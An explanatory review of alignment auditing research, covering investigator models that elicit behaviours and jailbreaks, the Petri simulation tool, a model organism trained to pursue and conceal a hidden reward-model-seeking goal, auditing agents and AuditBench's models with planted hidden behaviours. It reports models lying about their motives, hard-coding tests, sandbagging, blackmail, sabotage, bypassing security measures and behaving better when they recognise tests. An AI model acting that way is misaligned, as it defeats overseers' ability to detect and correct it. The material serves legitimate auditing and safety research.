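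DPO makes the prompts more effective, but some runs ended up mostly instructing the target to repeat the text. This is a valid solution that reveals almost nothing about the target. The third stage uses the reward

$$r_i(x, y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_\theta^{(i-1)}(x \mid y)$$

where $p_\theta^{(i-1)}$ is a mixture of the investigators from earlier rounds and $\lambda = \beta_1 - \beta_2$. If round one learned repetition, repetition earns less in round two. The researchers show that this procedure is a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method in optimisation. In later rounds, the investigator learned to put a table of relevant facts before the text, or to write a passage that the text would naturally continue.

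They tested each stage on 4,096 texts that the target had written from known prompts. The scores in the first two columns are log-probabilities, so higher is better:

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best prompt for each text | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse model | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

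DPO produces the best prompts on average, while the combined investigator produces the best single prompt. Variety is therefore worth some loss in average quality if the auditor can try many prompts and keep the best.

#### Behaviours described in words

An auditor usually wants to elicit a kind of behaviour rather than an exact text. Li and colleagues specify the behaviour with a rubric, a question about the target's answer, such as whether it recommends bottled water where the tap water is safe. One investigator writes an answer that meets the rubric, and a second finds a prompt that makes the target give that answer. Training a single investigator to find prompts directly from the rubric worked much worse.

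The test gave the investigator 25 attempts at each of 3,600 rubrics about common misconceptions and 3,804 about behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual. The combined investigator succeeded on 85.2% of the misconceptions and 80.7% of the psychiatric behaviours. The reverse model alone reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so reinforcement learning and the penalty together added only 3.5 and 5.2 points. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, the same model as the target, so it may share the misconceptions it was supposed to detect.

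Li and colleagues also tested 50 requests that a model should refuse, and the investigator got the target to comply with all of them, again with 25 attempts each. The grader sometimes counts a failure as a success. The same prompts worked on 98% of the requests with Llama 3.3 70B, but on at most 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of that transfer came from tricks people had already invented. When the researchers replaced the real conversations in the first stage with synthetic ones, the investigator still succeeded every time on its own target, but the rate on Claude fell to zero and the best rate on GPT-4o fell to 8%. Much of what an investigator learns is evidently specific to its target, so if its prompts fail on another model, that is weak evidence that the other model lacks the behaviour.

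A rubric counts as a success in these rates if any of its 25 attempts works. If each attempt had an independent 7.3% chance of working, 85% of the rubrics would succeed. A success therefore shows that the model can produce the behaviour after some prompt, but not how often it does so for ordinary users.

### Behaviours too rare to observe by sampling

If an agent samples 1,000 answers to a prompt and none shows the behaviour, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but may not be zero. Even very low rates matter at deployment scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a given behaviour, and use these probabilities to forecast risk over far more queries than they test.

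Rare behaviours also make it hard to train an investigator. If the target never shows the behaviour, every prompt gets the same score and the investigator has nothing to learn from. Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, developed the propensity bound (PRBO) to address this. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes PRBO as a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's answers meet a criterion written in plain language. Transluce used it when training investigators to write realistic prompts for open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen.

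The method takes answers from a second source, called the proposal, that shows the behaviour more readily. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes the reward for an answer $y$ from the proposal $q$ as the judge's score $S(x,y)$ plus a correction for how likely the target $p_M$ is to give the same answer:

$$R(x, y) = S(x, y) + \log p_M(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)$$

The average of this reward is a lower bound because of a general fact about logarithms, which is that the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs:

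$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_M}\left[e^{S(x,y)}\right] = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, e^{S(x,y)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

If $S$ is the log of the probability that the answer meets the criterion, the left side is the log of the rate at which the target shows the behaviour on prompt $x$. For example, the proposal could be the target model with an extra instruction to recommend bottled water. Suppose all its answers do so, making $S$ zero, and the average difference between the two log-probabilities is −7. Then the unmodified target recommends bottled water at a rate of at least $e^{-7}$, or about once in 1,100 answers. An investigator can improve its prompts by raising this lower bound, long before anyone sees the unmodified target recommend bottled water.

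The bound is close to the true rate only if the proposal writes the kind of answers the target would write when it shows the behaviour. If the target would recommend bottled water in passing and the proposal always recommends it at length, the bound may be far below the true rate. A high PRBO is therefore evidence for the behaviour, subject to the judge's errors, but a low PRBO doesn't show that the behaviour is rare. PRBO also applies to one prompt at a time, and an investigator may spend thousands of steps optimising a prompt that no user will ever write.

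Other methods estimate the rate itself, and their estimates can be too high or too low. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* mixes the target's predictions with those of a second model and infers the target's rate from the rates in the mixtures. One reader objected that the second model might misbehave differently. If it tends to use the insult "numbskull" and the target tends to use "buffoon", mixing them can give the wrong rate for insults as a whole.

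### Simulated conversations

Some behaviours appear only over a long conversation or when the model has tools, so an investigator that writes one prompt will miss them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source system that simulates such situations and needs only black-box access. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario and what to look for. Petri then does the following:

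1. An auditor agent sets up the scenario. It writes the target's instructions, invents tools for it and plays the user.
2. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
3. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. It can also write the beginning of the target's reply.
4. A judge model extracts quotations from the transcript, then summarises it and scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user, from 1 to 10.

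Collecting the quotations first reduced the number of details that the judge made up. For the bottled-water claim, a seed instruction might tell the auditor to play a traveller who plans a week in a city with safe tap water and never mentions drinks, since mentioning them could prompt the target to bring up bottled water. Early auditors often asked leading questions. In Anthropic's example, one asked a target whether any authorities should know about a problem. The target's answer then shows that it follows suggestions, which is different from raising the matter itself. The same problem arises if the auditor writes too much of the target's reply.

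In its first large test, Petri ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, giving each target 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores on each dimension. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because many seed instructions don't try to produce the behaviour that a given dimension measures. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 was more lenient than other judges towards OpenAI's models.

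#### Testing what causes a behaviour

Petri can also run controlled comparisons. While reading transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's researchers identified four factors that might lead a model to report wrongdoing at a fictional company to outsiders. They then changed each factor in turn and tested several models. Models were more likely to report wrongdoing when they worked autonomously towards a goal that conflicted with it, and when the company's leaders were implicated. Some models still reported activities that the scenario stated were harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

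The fourth factor was the presence of dramatic hints, such as a note that a regulator must not find out. These had a measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. An agent that had read only the Sonnet transcripts could easily have reported that such hints affect language models in general.

In another experiment, the auditor tested whether the target's answers depended on its written reasoning. It asked a logic question, rewrote the target's reasoning to imply the opposite answer, rolled back the conversation and made the target continue from the altered reasoning. If the answer stayed the same, the target had not depended on what it wrote. Across 8,000 questions, reasoning models ignored the altered reasoning more often when the question was easier. The method works like an ablation, except that it changes text instead of activations.

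#### Whether the target believes the scenario

A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Petri's conversations contain many clues that they are tests. In one, the messages were dated 2024, before some targets' training data ended. The auditor also asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real users and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Anthropic expected that Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores in the more extreme scenarios were slight underestimates for this reason.

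Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make scenarios more realistic. Petri has been part of Anthropic's alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. People still have to supply most of the ideas for scenarios, because Anthropic found the models of 2025 poor at inventing realistic ones. A feature with a tested effect could also provide ideas, since it suggests a specific behaviour to look for. But if the target model behaves well in every simulation, the feature may have no effect in ordinary use, or the target may have recognised the test.

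## Identifying a hidden objective in an auditing game

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden goal, and a second group, or an agent, tries to find it. Researchers need to know the goal in advance to measure how often auditors find it. Simulated conversations can reveal that a model recommends bottled water, adds atomic numbers to its answers and puts chocolate in omelettes, but not whether one goal explains all three.

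### The planted goal

The best-known game of this kind uses the model organism that Marks and colleagues made from Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the model had read descriptions of 52 errors and learned to exploit 47 of them, it readily admitted that it wanted high scores, so an auditor could have found its objective by asking. The researchers therefore also trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. If an auditor asks the finished model why it put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it might answer that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

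Marks and colleagues call the goal reward-model sycophancy, which means doing whatever the model believes reward models rate highly. Their main evidence is that the model also exploits errors that training never rewarded. The 52 errors share no subject or style and are linked only by the model's belief that each one earns a high score, so learning 47 of them as separate habits would not explain why the model exploits the other five.

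That counts against separate habits, but a goal is not the only other explanation. Here is what four explanations predict for the held-out errors, and for new errors that the model reads about only in its prompt:

| Explanation | Held-out errors | New error, attributed to reward models | New error, attributed to mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | No change | No change | No change |
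| Following any suggestion in the prompt | No change | More common | More common |
| Copying the AI systems in the documents | More common | Unclear | No change |
| Seeking high scores from reward models | More common | More common | No change |

The model adopted new errors more readily when the prompt attributed them to reward models, which fits the last row best. The third row is harder to rule out because the invented documents explicitly discussed AI systems that exploit these errors, and the model may have learned to behave like them.

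One way to check would be to test a version of the model that was trained on the documents but not rewarded for exploiting the errors. *When are concealment features learned* describes Anthropic's open replication of the model organism on Llama 3.3 70B, which includes a checkpoint from each of three stages of training. The first was trained only on the documents, the second was also trained to exploit the errors, and the third was also trained to resist questioning. If the first showed the held-out behaviours about as often as the second, copying would be a good explanation for them.

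#### A goal needs beliefs to predict anything

The hypothesis that the model does whatever it thinks reward models like doesn't predict the chocolate or the atomic numbers unless the auditor also knows what the model believes about reward models. A full explanation therefore needs both a goal and a set of beliefs, and an auditor can test it in two ways. If the auditor can learn the beliefs, for example from the training data, it can predict behaviours it hasn't looked for yet. Otherwise, it can give the model a new belief in the prompt and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

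The second test works on an ordinary model, where nobody held any behaviours back from training. It can also separate two explanations that fit the same observations. Suppose a model recommends bottled water and savings accounts, and an agent can't tell whether it has a commercial bias or is optimising for high scores from reward models. The agent could show it an invented report that reward models give low scores to product recommendations. The model should then stop recommending products if it is optimising for scores, and continue if it has a commercial bias.

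### Four human teams

In the study by Marks and colleagues, a red team trained the model in secret and four blue teams investigated it. The blue teams knew something was wrong with the model but didn't know how the red team had trained it. Three of them also received a representative sample of the training data.

After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to submit a root cause for it, along with a list of other bad behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviours to the model exploiting systematic errors in reward models, and identify the 52 errors.

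The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its many odd answers. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also started its answer for it with a private note about what to avoid mentioning, and the model sometimes continued the note by saying that it should not mention reward models.

All three teams with training data won, and the team without it lost. This suggests that the data helped, but if it had made no difference and exactly one team was going to lose, there would still have been a one-in-four chance of it being the team without data. The winners' methods are better evidence that the data helped. Each winning team found the small part of the training data that described the errors, and could then get the full list by reading the documents or by asking the model for everything it knew about errors in reward models.

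A team could therefore win largely by finding the documents that contained the answer. Marks and colleagues point out that auditors can't count on this in practice, because a real model's problems may not come from a small set of documents. For example, a goal that develops during reinforcement learning might not appear in any document.

#### Getting the model to question itself

Marks and colleagues also got information out of the model through chat alone, by having it write both the user's and the assistant's turns. Training had taught the model to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but had not taught it how to behave as the user. The simulated user sometimes asked directly about the real cause of the odd behaviour. An auditor could treat such a question as a hypothesis and test it, but the question itself is not evidence that the hypothesis is true.

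#### What the SAE added

The fastest team used an SAE and needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the text "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. The team could read the training passages that most strongly activated each feature. One feature was most active on passages about errors in reward models, which led the team to the documents.

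Marks and colleagues first thought that the SAE had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. They later noticed that the prompt and the documents were both about AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so a tool that only matched text by meaning might have found the same passages. They tested this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Given the same sentence as the query, it found the documents as well as the SAE had.

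The SAE did better than semantic search when the auditor started from a behaviour instead of a suspicion. For example, if the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, a semantic search of the training data for similar text returns other recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included several about cooking, but also some about errors in reward models. The researchers turned the reward-model features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

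These steps make up nearly the full argument from a feature to a claim about a goal. The feature's label suggests why the recipe includes chocolate, the intervention tests whether the feature affects the recipe, and the held-out errors test whether the same reason applies elsewhere.

### An agent plays the same game

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes an agent that plays this game with no human help. The agent can chat with the target, search its training data and examine its internals with interpretability tools. People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. But with an agent, researchers can start hundreds of copies from the same point, with and without a given tool, and compare how often they win.

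In a published run, the agent first checked its notes folder, which was empty, and then wrote a file describing its task. According to this file, the model it was auditing had intentional alignment issues and had been fine-tuned on highly rewarded answers, then trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The human teams did not have these details. Before running many experiments, the agent hypothesized that reward-model training had given the model a commercial bias. Only the part about reward-model training was right, and it may have come from the agent's instructions.

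#### From a feature to a behaviour

In the bottled-water run that Anthropic used to introduce the agent, the interpretability tools only suggested what to test. The agent then confirmed that the model recommends bottled water, which didn't depend on whether a feature's label was accurate or whether the feature caused the recommendations. But the agent had found only one of 52 behaviours and not their cause. Bottled water also suggests the wrong cause, so an agent that has just confirmed this behaviour will naturally look next for other products the model promotes.

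*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent solves the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tends to fixate on its early hypotheses. In the run without the SAE tool, the agent first guessed that the model had a commercial bias. Nearly 100 turns later, it searched the training data and got more than 175 matches, which overturned that guess. It spent most of the turns in between chatting with the model and cataloguing its behaviour.

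In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reading-group notes on Anthropic's post of the same name, Boyer (2025) lists other weaknesses of the agent. It often reads only the first page of a tool's results, loses track of its tasks and is hard to prompt into using its tools well. Each run takes three to eight hours, compared with 90 minutes for the fastest human.

Boyer also notes that the agent needs either semantic search or the interpretability tools to win, and that it does far worse when the interpretability tools cover all three of the model's training datasets. This is probably because the invented documents were in the pretraining data, and examples from the other two datasets make them harder to find. Limiting the tools to the right dataset gives away part of the answer, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know which dataset to choose.

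### What a winning report contains

Anthropic counted the run with no SAE tool as a success because the agent had found the invented research on reward models. But the final report describes the target poorly. It lists 139 behaviours, while the red team planted only 52, so at least 87 entries must be duplicates, side effects or mistakes.

Some entries are duplicates. Bottled water, for example, appears under both commercial manipulation and travel. Other entries, such as "coordinated fabrication suggesting deliberate content creation", are not behaviours.

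The wording of several entries suggests that the agent never saw the behaviours they describe. They say the target "penalizes" calling animals cute, recommending stretches and using English loanwords in Hindi, which is a word for what a reward model does, not a chatbot. The agent had found descriptions of more than 25 further behaviours in the training data at turn 606, and it probably copied these entries from there. Some of them may well be true of the target, but the report presents claims about what the documents contain as claims about what the model does.

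The rules of the game encourage this, because a team needs the full list to win and reading the documents is the quickest way to get it. Testing each entry would take several prompts to both the target and an ordinary model. At ten answers per behaviour from each model, 139 behaviours would take 2,780 answers, which is a lot to collect by hand but not for an agent that can write scripts.

The report also never identifies what the model is trying to do. It attributes the behaviours to training on fabricated content, which explains where they came from but not why the model acts on that content. A model that had merely memorised the documents could answer questions about the errors without exploiting any of them. The agent's one general test of its explanation was to tell the model in its instructions to stop, and every behaviour stopped. The agent took this as proof that the model had learned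 the behaviours from training content. But instructions can suppress most things a chatbot does, whatever their cause, so the test couldn't have distinguished between the explanations.

### Pooling ten runs

To deal with fixation, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and gave their findings to another agent, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. According to Boyer, this agent starts with ten randomly chosen reports from earlier runs.

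Suppose each report has a probability $p = 0.13$ of containing the right answer. The probability that at least one of ten does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10} = 1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$$

So the pooling agent should have seen the right answer about 75% of the time, but it won only 42%.

The runs' tendency to make the same mistakes can't explain the gap, provided that the ten reports are a random sample of runs that started from the same state. If nine agents out of ten fixate on commercial bias, that lowers every run's chance of success, and the 13% already includes this effect. The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds follows from that 13%.

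The gap probably means that the pooling agent often fails to recognise the right report. On average, 1.3 of the ten reports are right, and the other eight or nine may agree with each other. Different ways of choosing among the reports give very different results:

| Rule for choosing | Expected wins |
|---|---|
| Always recognise a right report | 75% |
| Accept the right answer if at least two reports contain it | 38% |
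| Accept the right answer if most reports contain it | Under 0.1% |

The second rule comes close to the observed 42%, but so would many others. The pooling agent can also run its own experiments, so it should sometimes win even when no report is correct. Its failure to recognise correct reports is therefore slightly worse than the difference between 75% and 42% suggests.

The gap doesn't depend much on the exact success rate of single runs. At 10% instead of 13%, the pool would still include a correct report 65% of the time, and the rate would have to be about 5% to bring this down to 42%. If the pooling agent has trouble recognizing the correct report, more runs wouldn't help much. Thirty reports would include a correct one more than 98% of the time, but the agent would also have to reject about 26 wrong ones.

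Held-out prediction could help here by giving the pooling agent a way to choose between reports that doesn't depend on how many runs agree. Each report would have to use its explanation to predict behaviours that its run hadn't tested. The pooling agent would then test these predictions on the target and on an ordinary model, and keep the explanation whose predictions did best.

### Reasons to discount the figures

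The researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it. They took measures against overfitting, but they warn that the results may still be unrepresentative. For example, according to Boyer, the agent doesn't use its tools well without detailed prompting, and prompts that work for this target may reflect what the developers knew about its secret. The same agent would probably succeed less often on a new target.

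The game also has only one target. Few real models will have dozens of conspicuous behaviours that follow from one set of documents, as this one does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has since provided 56 models with hidden behaviours, which allows a much broader test. Because the agent knows that something is wrong with the target, its success rate doesn't show how often it would report a hidden goal in a model that has none.

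Anthropic adds that its agents are imperfect stand-ins for human auditors. The agents sometimes forget what they have already tried during an investigation, which people rarely do. A tool that helps an agent might therefore help a human auditor much less, or much more.

However, the 13% is from July 2025, and more recent models are much better at long tasks. An agent that keeps better notes and reads all of its search results would avoid some of these failures. It's less clear that a better model would test its conclusions differently, because the game rewards an agent for finding the right documents whether or not it tests what it concludes from them.

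### Two companion agents

Anthropic released two other agents with the first, and both rely on behaviour alone. The evaluation agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything concerning, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This result required a person to review many possibly concerning conversations. Boyer reports that the agent attempted each of 255 scenarios twice and that a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations.

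These targets were easier to make than the model organism because the researchers put each behaviour in the model's instructions instead of training it in. As a result, the red-teaming agent sometimes found the behaviour by getting the target to reveal its instructions, which wouldn't work on a model trained to have the behaviour.

Boyer notes that the evaluation agent failed on research sandbagging, which is deliberately doing poor research, and on hard-coding, where the model writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The first agent also missed both when it searched for the same ten behaviours by chat alone. One reader of Anthropic's post argued that the agents seem to miss the most dangerous behaviours. The agents may miss them because these behaviours only appear when the task is difficult. A model doesn't need to hard-code the tests for an easy program, and Boyer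 reports that the red-teaming agent's coding problems were not very hard.

The same reader asked whether a misaligned model would report misalignment in a copy of itself. This matters because Anthropic uses Claude models to audit other Claude models. The reader suggested testing this by planting a behaviour in the auditor and having it audit its own copies.

### Audits of released models

Anthropic used these agents on Claude 4 before its release. The red-teaming agent found, for example, that the model tends to drift into a state that Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". The investigator agent also found problems such as harmful content generation but, according to Boyer, missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail and excessive independence. By January 2026, a person working with an automated agent had identified, in a test, three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company,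 without wrongly flagging two harmless ones (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*).

More recent audits use model internals on a larger scale. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from the last phase of the model's training and flagged some of them using SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion set of notes, gives the threshold as the 99th percentile of a feature's activation. In some flagged transcripts, the model manipulated others strategically, bypassed security measures or broke rules while features related to guilt were active.

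The pipeline is a filter rather than an auditing agent, because it doesn't propose or test explanations. Its accuracy is also hard to judge. If the percentile cutoff is computed from the same transcripts, the pipeline will flag about 1% of them for each feature even if the model never misbehaves. With 20 unrelated features, it would flag about 18%. The number of flagged transcripts is therefore a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves. The number of episodes the pipeline missed is also unknown, because ordinary training has no record of which episodes contain misbehavior.

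Anthropic's researchers typically work in the opposite direction. They first find transcripts in which the model behaves in a concerning way, then look for important features active in those transcripts, according to Der, Kamath and Thompson's *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*. This avoids relying on a feature's label to find the problem. But it can't reveal a goal that hasn't yet affected the model's behaviour, and finding such goals is the main reason to look inside a model.

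The Mythos Preview audit also tested for causal effects by intervening on the model. Steering it towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, and steering it towards negative emotions made it take fewer. This would have been hard to guess from the labels, since a reader would more likely expect distress to cause destructive behaviour.

Another tool, the activation verbalizer, is an earlier version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic trained to describe in plain language what the activations at a single token mean. It may confabulate, so the auditors treated a concept as solid evidence only if it appeared consistently in the descriptions of several tokens. This rule helps with random errors but not systematic ones, because every description comes from the same network. If the network tends to produce descriptions of deception for any text about secrets, it will do so at every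 token. The auditors could check for this by running the verbalizer on transcripts that contain similar words but no deception.

Tools that read a model's activations may not help agents predict what the model will do. In a 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, agents had to predict how a model's behaviour would change after an edit to its prompt. Agents with these tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

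## Choosing tools for an auditing agent

A tool that helps an agent win an auditing game on one target may fail on a model trained differently. To check this, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the same agent on all 56 model organisms in AuditBench, with one set of tools at a time.

Each target is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others depend on the context. One model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

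### How the targets learned and hid their behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The second method gives the model descriptions of PRISM-4's behaviour but no example conversations, much like the first stage of training for the reward-model organism.

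Many of these models described their hidden behaviour when asked. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on transcripts on about 9%. To make the targets harder, they used an automated red team to collect confessions and a language model to rewrite them so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it suppressed confessions more than SFT did. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 targets.

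The latest version of the paper corrects an error in the March results. About 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer, so the KTO models often went on to write the user's next message. The researchers found this by having a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviour that nobody had planted, a rare example of an audit revealing an accidental flaw. After they corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, an agent with no special tools succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with about 37% in March.

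The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It is told that the target has a planted behaviour and investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens. It then makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if a language model judges that any guess matches the true behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, so every overall success rate is an average of 896 runs.

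This test is lenient because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong, and the agent doesn't have to know which one is right. So the rates aren't comparable with the 13% from the reward-model game, where an agent had to identify one specific goal. Like that game, AuditBench has no harmless targets, so it can't measure false alarms.

### Which tools helped

By default, the agent can only chat with the target and write the target's instructions. Three of the extra tools change how the target produces text. With prefilling, the agent writes the start of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's message, a method also used by the human teams in the study by Marks and colleagues. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside the chat format.

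Each of these tools also has a scaffolded version. The agent can give a hint, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent receives the target's responses to all of them.

| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
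| Transcripts from Petri's simulated conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without scaffolding, the three sampling tools were no better than chat. The gain came from having another model write many varied inputs.

Most of that gain came from the targets trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with these models after SFT and 82.6% after KTO, so its average on the models trained on transcripts must be about 31%. Text completion probably works well on the document-trained models because they were trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4, and continuing plain text is a good way to get such a report back. A real model with a hidden goal may not have been trained on documents describing it, so the 31% figure is a better guide to how the tool would perform in a real audit.

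Petri had a mixed effect. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, the agent found the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 runs without them. But in only 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts did it find the model that withholds information to protect animals, compared with 60 by chat alone. Petri's default scenarios are mostly about sabotage, which few of these behaviours involve.

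### White-box tools and the target's training

AuditBench has five white-box tools: SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles (language models that answer questions about activations) and two kinds of steering. Their average success rate depends on how the researchers trained the target:

| Target trained on | Trained against confession with | Average of white-box tools compared with chat alone |
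|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points (46.9% and 40.2%) |
| Transcripts | SFT | +0.9 points (34.4% and 33.5%) |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

The tools performed very differently, which the average doesn't show. Honesty steering did worse than chat by 11 points on the first group and by 13.2 points across all targets, so it must have averaged about 14 points worse on the other three groups. Without it, the other four tools average about 51% on the first group. If its penalty was about the same for both KTO groups, the other four tools were only about one point worse than chat there. So most of the harm on KTO models probably comes from honesty steering, while the other tools stop helping.

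On the hardest group, the KTO models trained on transcripts, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat. Yet KTO barely affected the agent that could only chat, which averaged about 37% on the SFT models and 34% on the KTO models. This makes sense, because both methods leave the behaviour in place and only train the model not to describe it. Many of the tools seem to work by getting the model to describe its behaviour in unusual ways, and better training against confession blocks those descriptions too.

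Black-box tools also have a practical advantage because outside auditors generally get only black-box access to a model before its release, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). However, ordinary services don't support every black-box method. For example, many public chatbots don't allow enough control over the input to have the target write the user's turn.

### A case where SAE features helped

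One of the hidden behaviours is scepticism about regulating AI, which appears only in conversations about specific legislation. On the version of the model trained on documents and then with SFT, the default agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while the agent with SAE features identified it in 8.

The SAE tool runs the target on 50 general prompts, such as questions about its goals, and takes the 50 most active features at each token. Another language model then removes features about grammar or formatting, along with any token whose features don't form a coherent theme. For this target, the labels of the remaining features included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These labels led the agent to ask the target about AI policy until it found that the target was biased against regulation of AI in particular.

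As in the bottled-water run, the labels only suggested what to test, and the agent got its evidence from the target's answers.

A difference as large as 1 versus 8 successes would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the researchers chose this example from many combinations of tools and targets, and this target was one of the 12 they had used to tune the tools, including the SAE filter. The gain may be smaller on a target they hadn't used for tuning. Other tools also did better on this target, with 14 successes for activation oracles and 15 each for scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

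For the model that praises Anthropic researchers, scaffolded user sampling helped in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on transcripts. No white-box tool helped. When the target had to write a user's message, it often introduced the user as a researcher from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated users from different companies and found the favouritism.

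### Why good tools fail in an agent's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. In one test, a language model reads the tool's output from a fixed set of prompts and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge that knows the behaviour decides whether each output is strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

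**The agent doesn't use the tool enough.** In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably uncovered. Agents also often prefilled the target's answer with words it would probably have written anyway.

**The tool's output misleads the agent.** Honesty steering uses a direction computed from the difference between the target's activations on an honest response and on a deceptive one. The agent sees the steered answer next to the normal one. Steered models often admit to misalignment they don't have, so the agent notices a dramatic difference between the answers and spends time investigating a fault that doesn't exist. The tuning may have encouraged this, because the researchers chose the steering strength by counting how often coherent output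 contained evidence of the true behaviour. That measure doesn't penalise false confessions, which the agent can't distinguish from true ones.

An agent could check whether steering caused a confession by steering an ordinary model in the same way. If ordinary Llama also confesses to seeking power, the steering caused the confession. AuditBench's agent had no such control. Petri's transcripts caused a similar problem. Agents that read summaries of them sent about a third as many test messages to the target as the default agent, and half of those agents used the messages to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents without Petri almost never considered.

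**The agent sees the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion.** One target hard-codes the tests for impossible programming problems. The SAE tool found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, an excellent clue if you already know the answer, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another target grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy.

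This last problem means that the judge's test overstates a tool's usefulness, because a clue is much easier to recognise when you know what it points to. The other test, where a model guesses from the output alone, is closer to an agent's situation but still gives the model all the output at once. Sheshadri and colleagues used tests of this kind to tune their tools with little compute, then ran the full agent to compare them. They expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might well call the tools more often and ask better questions, although it would still need a control to recognise a false confession.

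### Activation oracles

An activation oracle was the best white-box tool in the March results. It lets the agent ask plain-language questions about the activations, such as whether the model is hiding something, whereas an SAE returns a list of feature labels.

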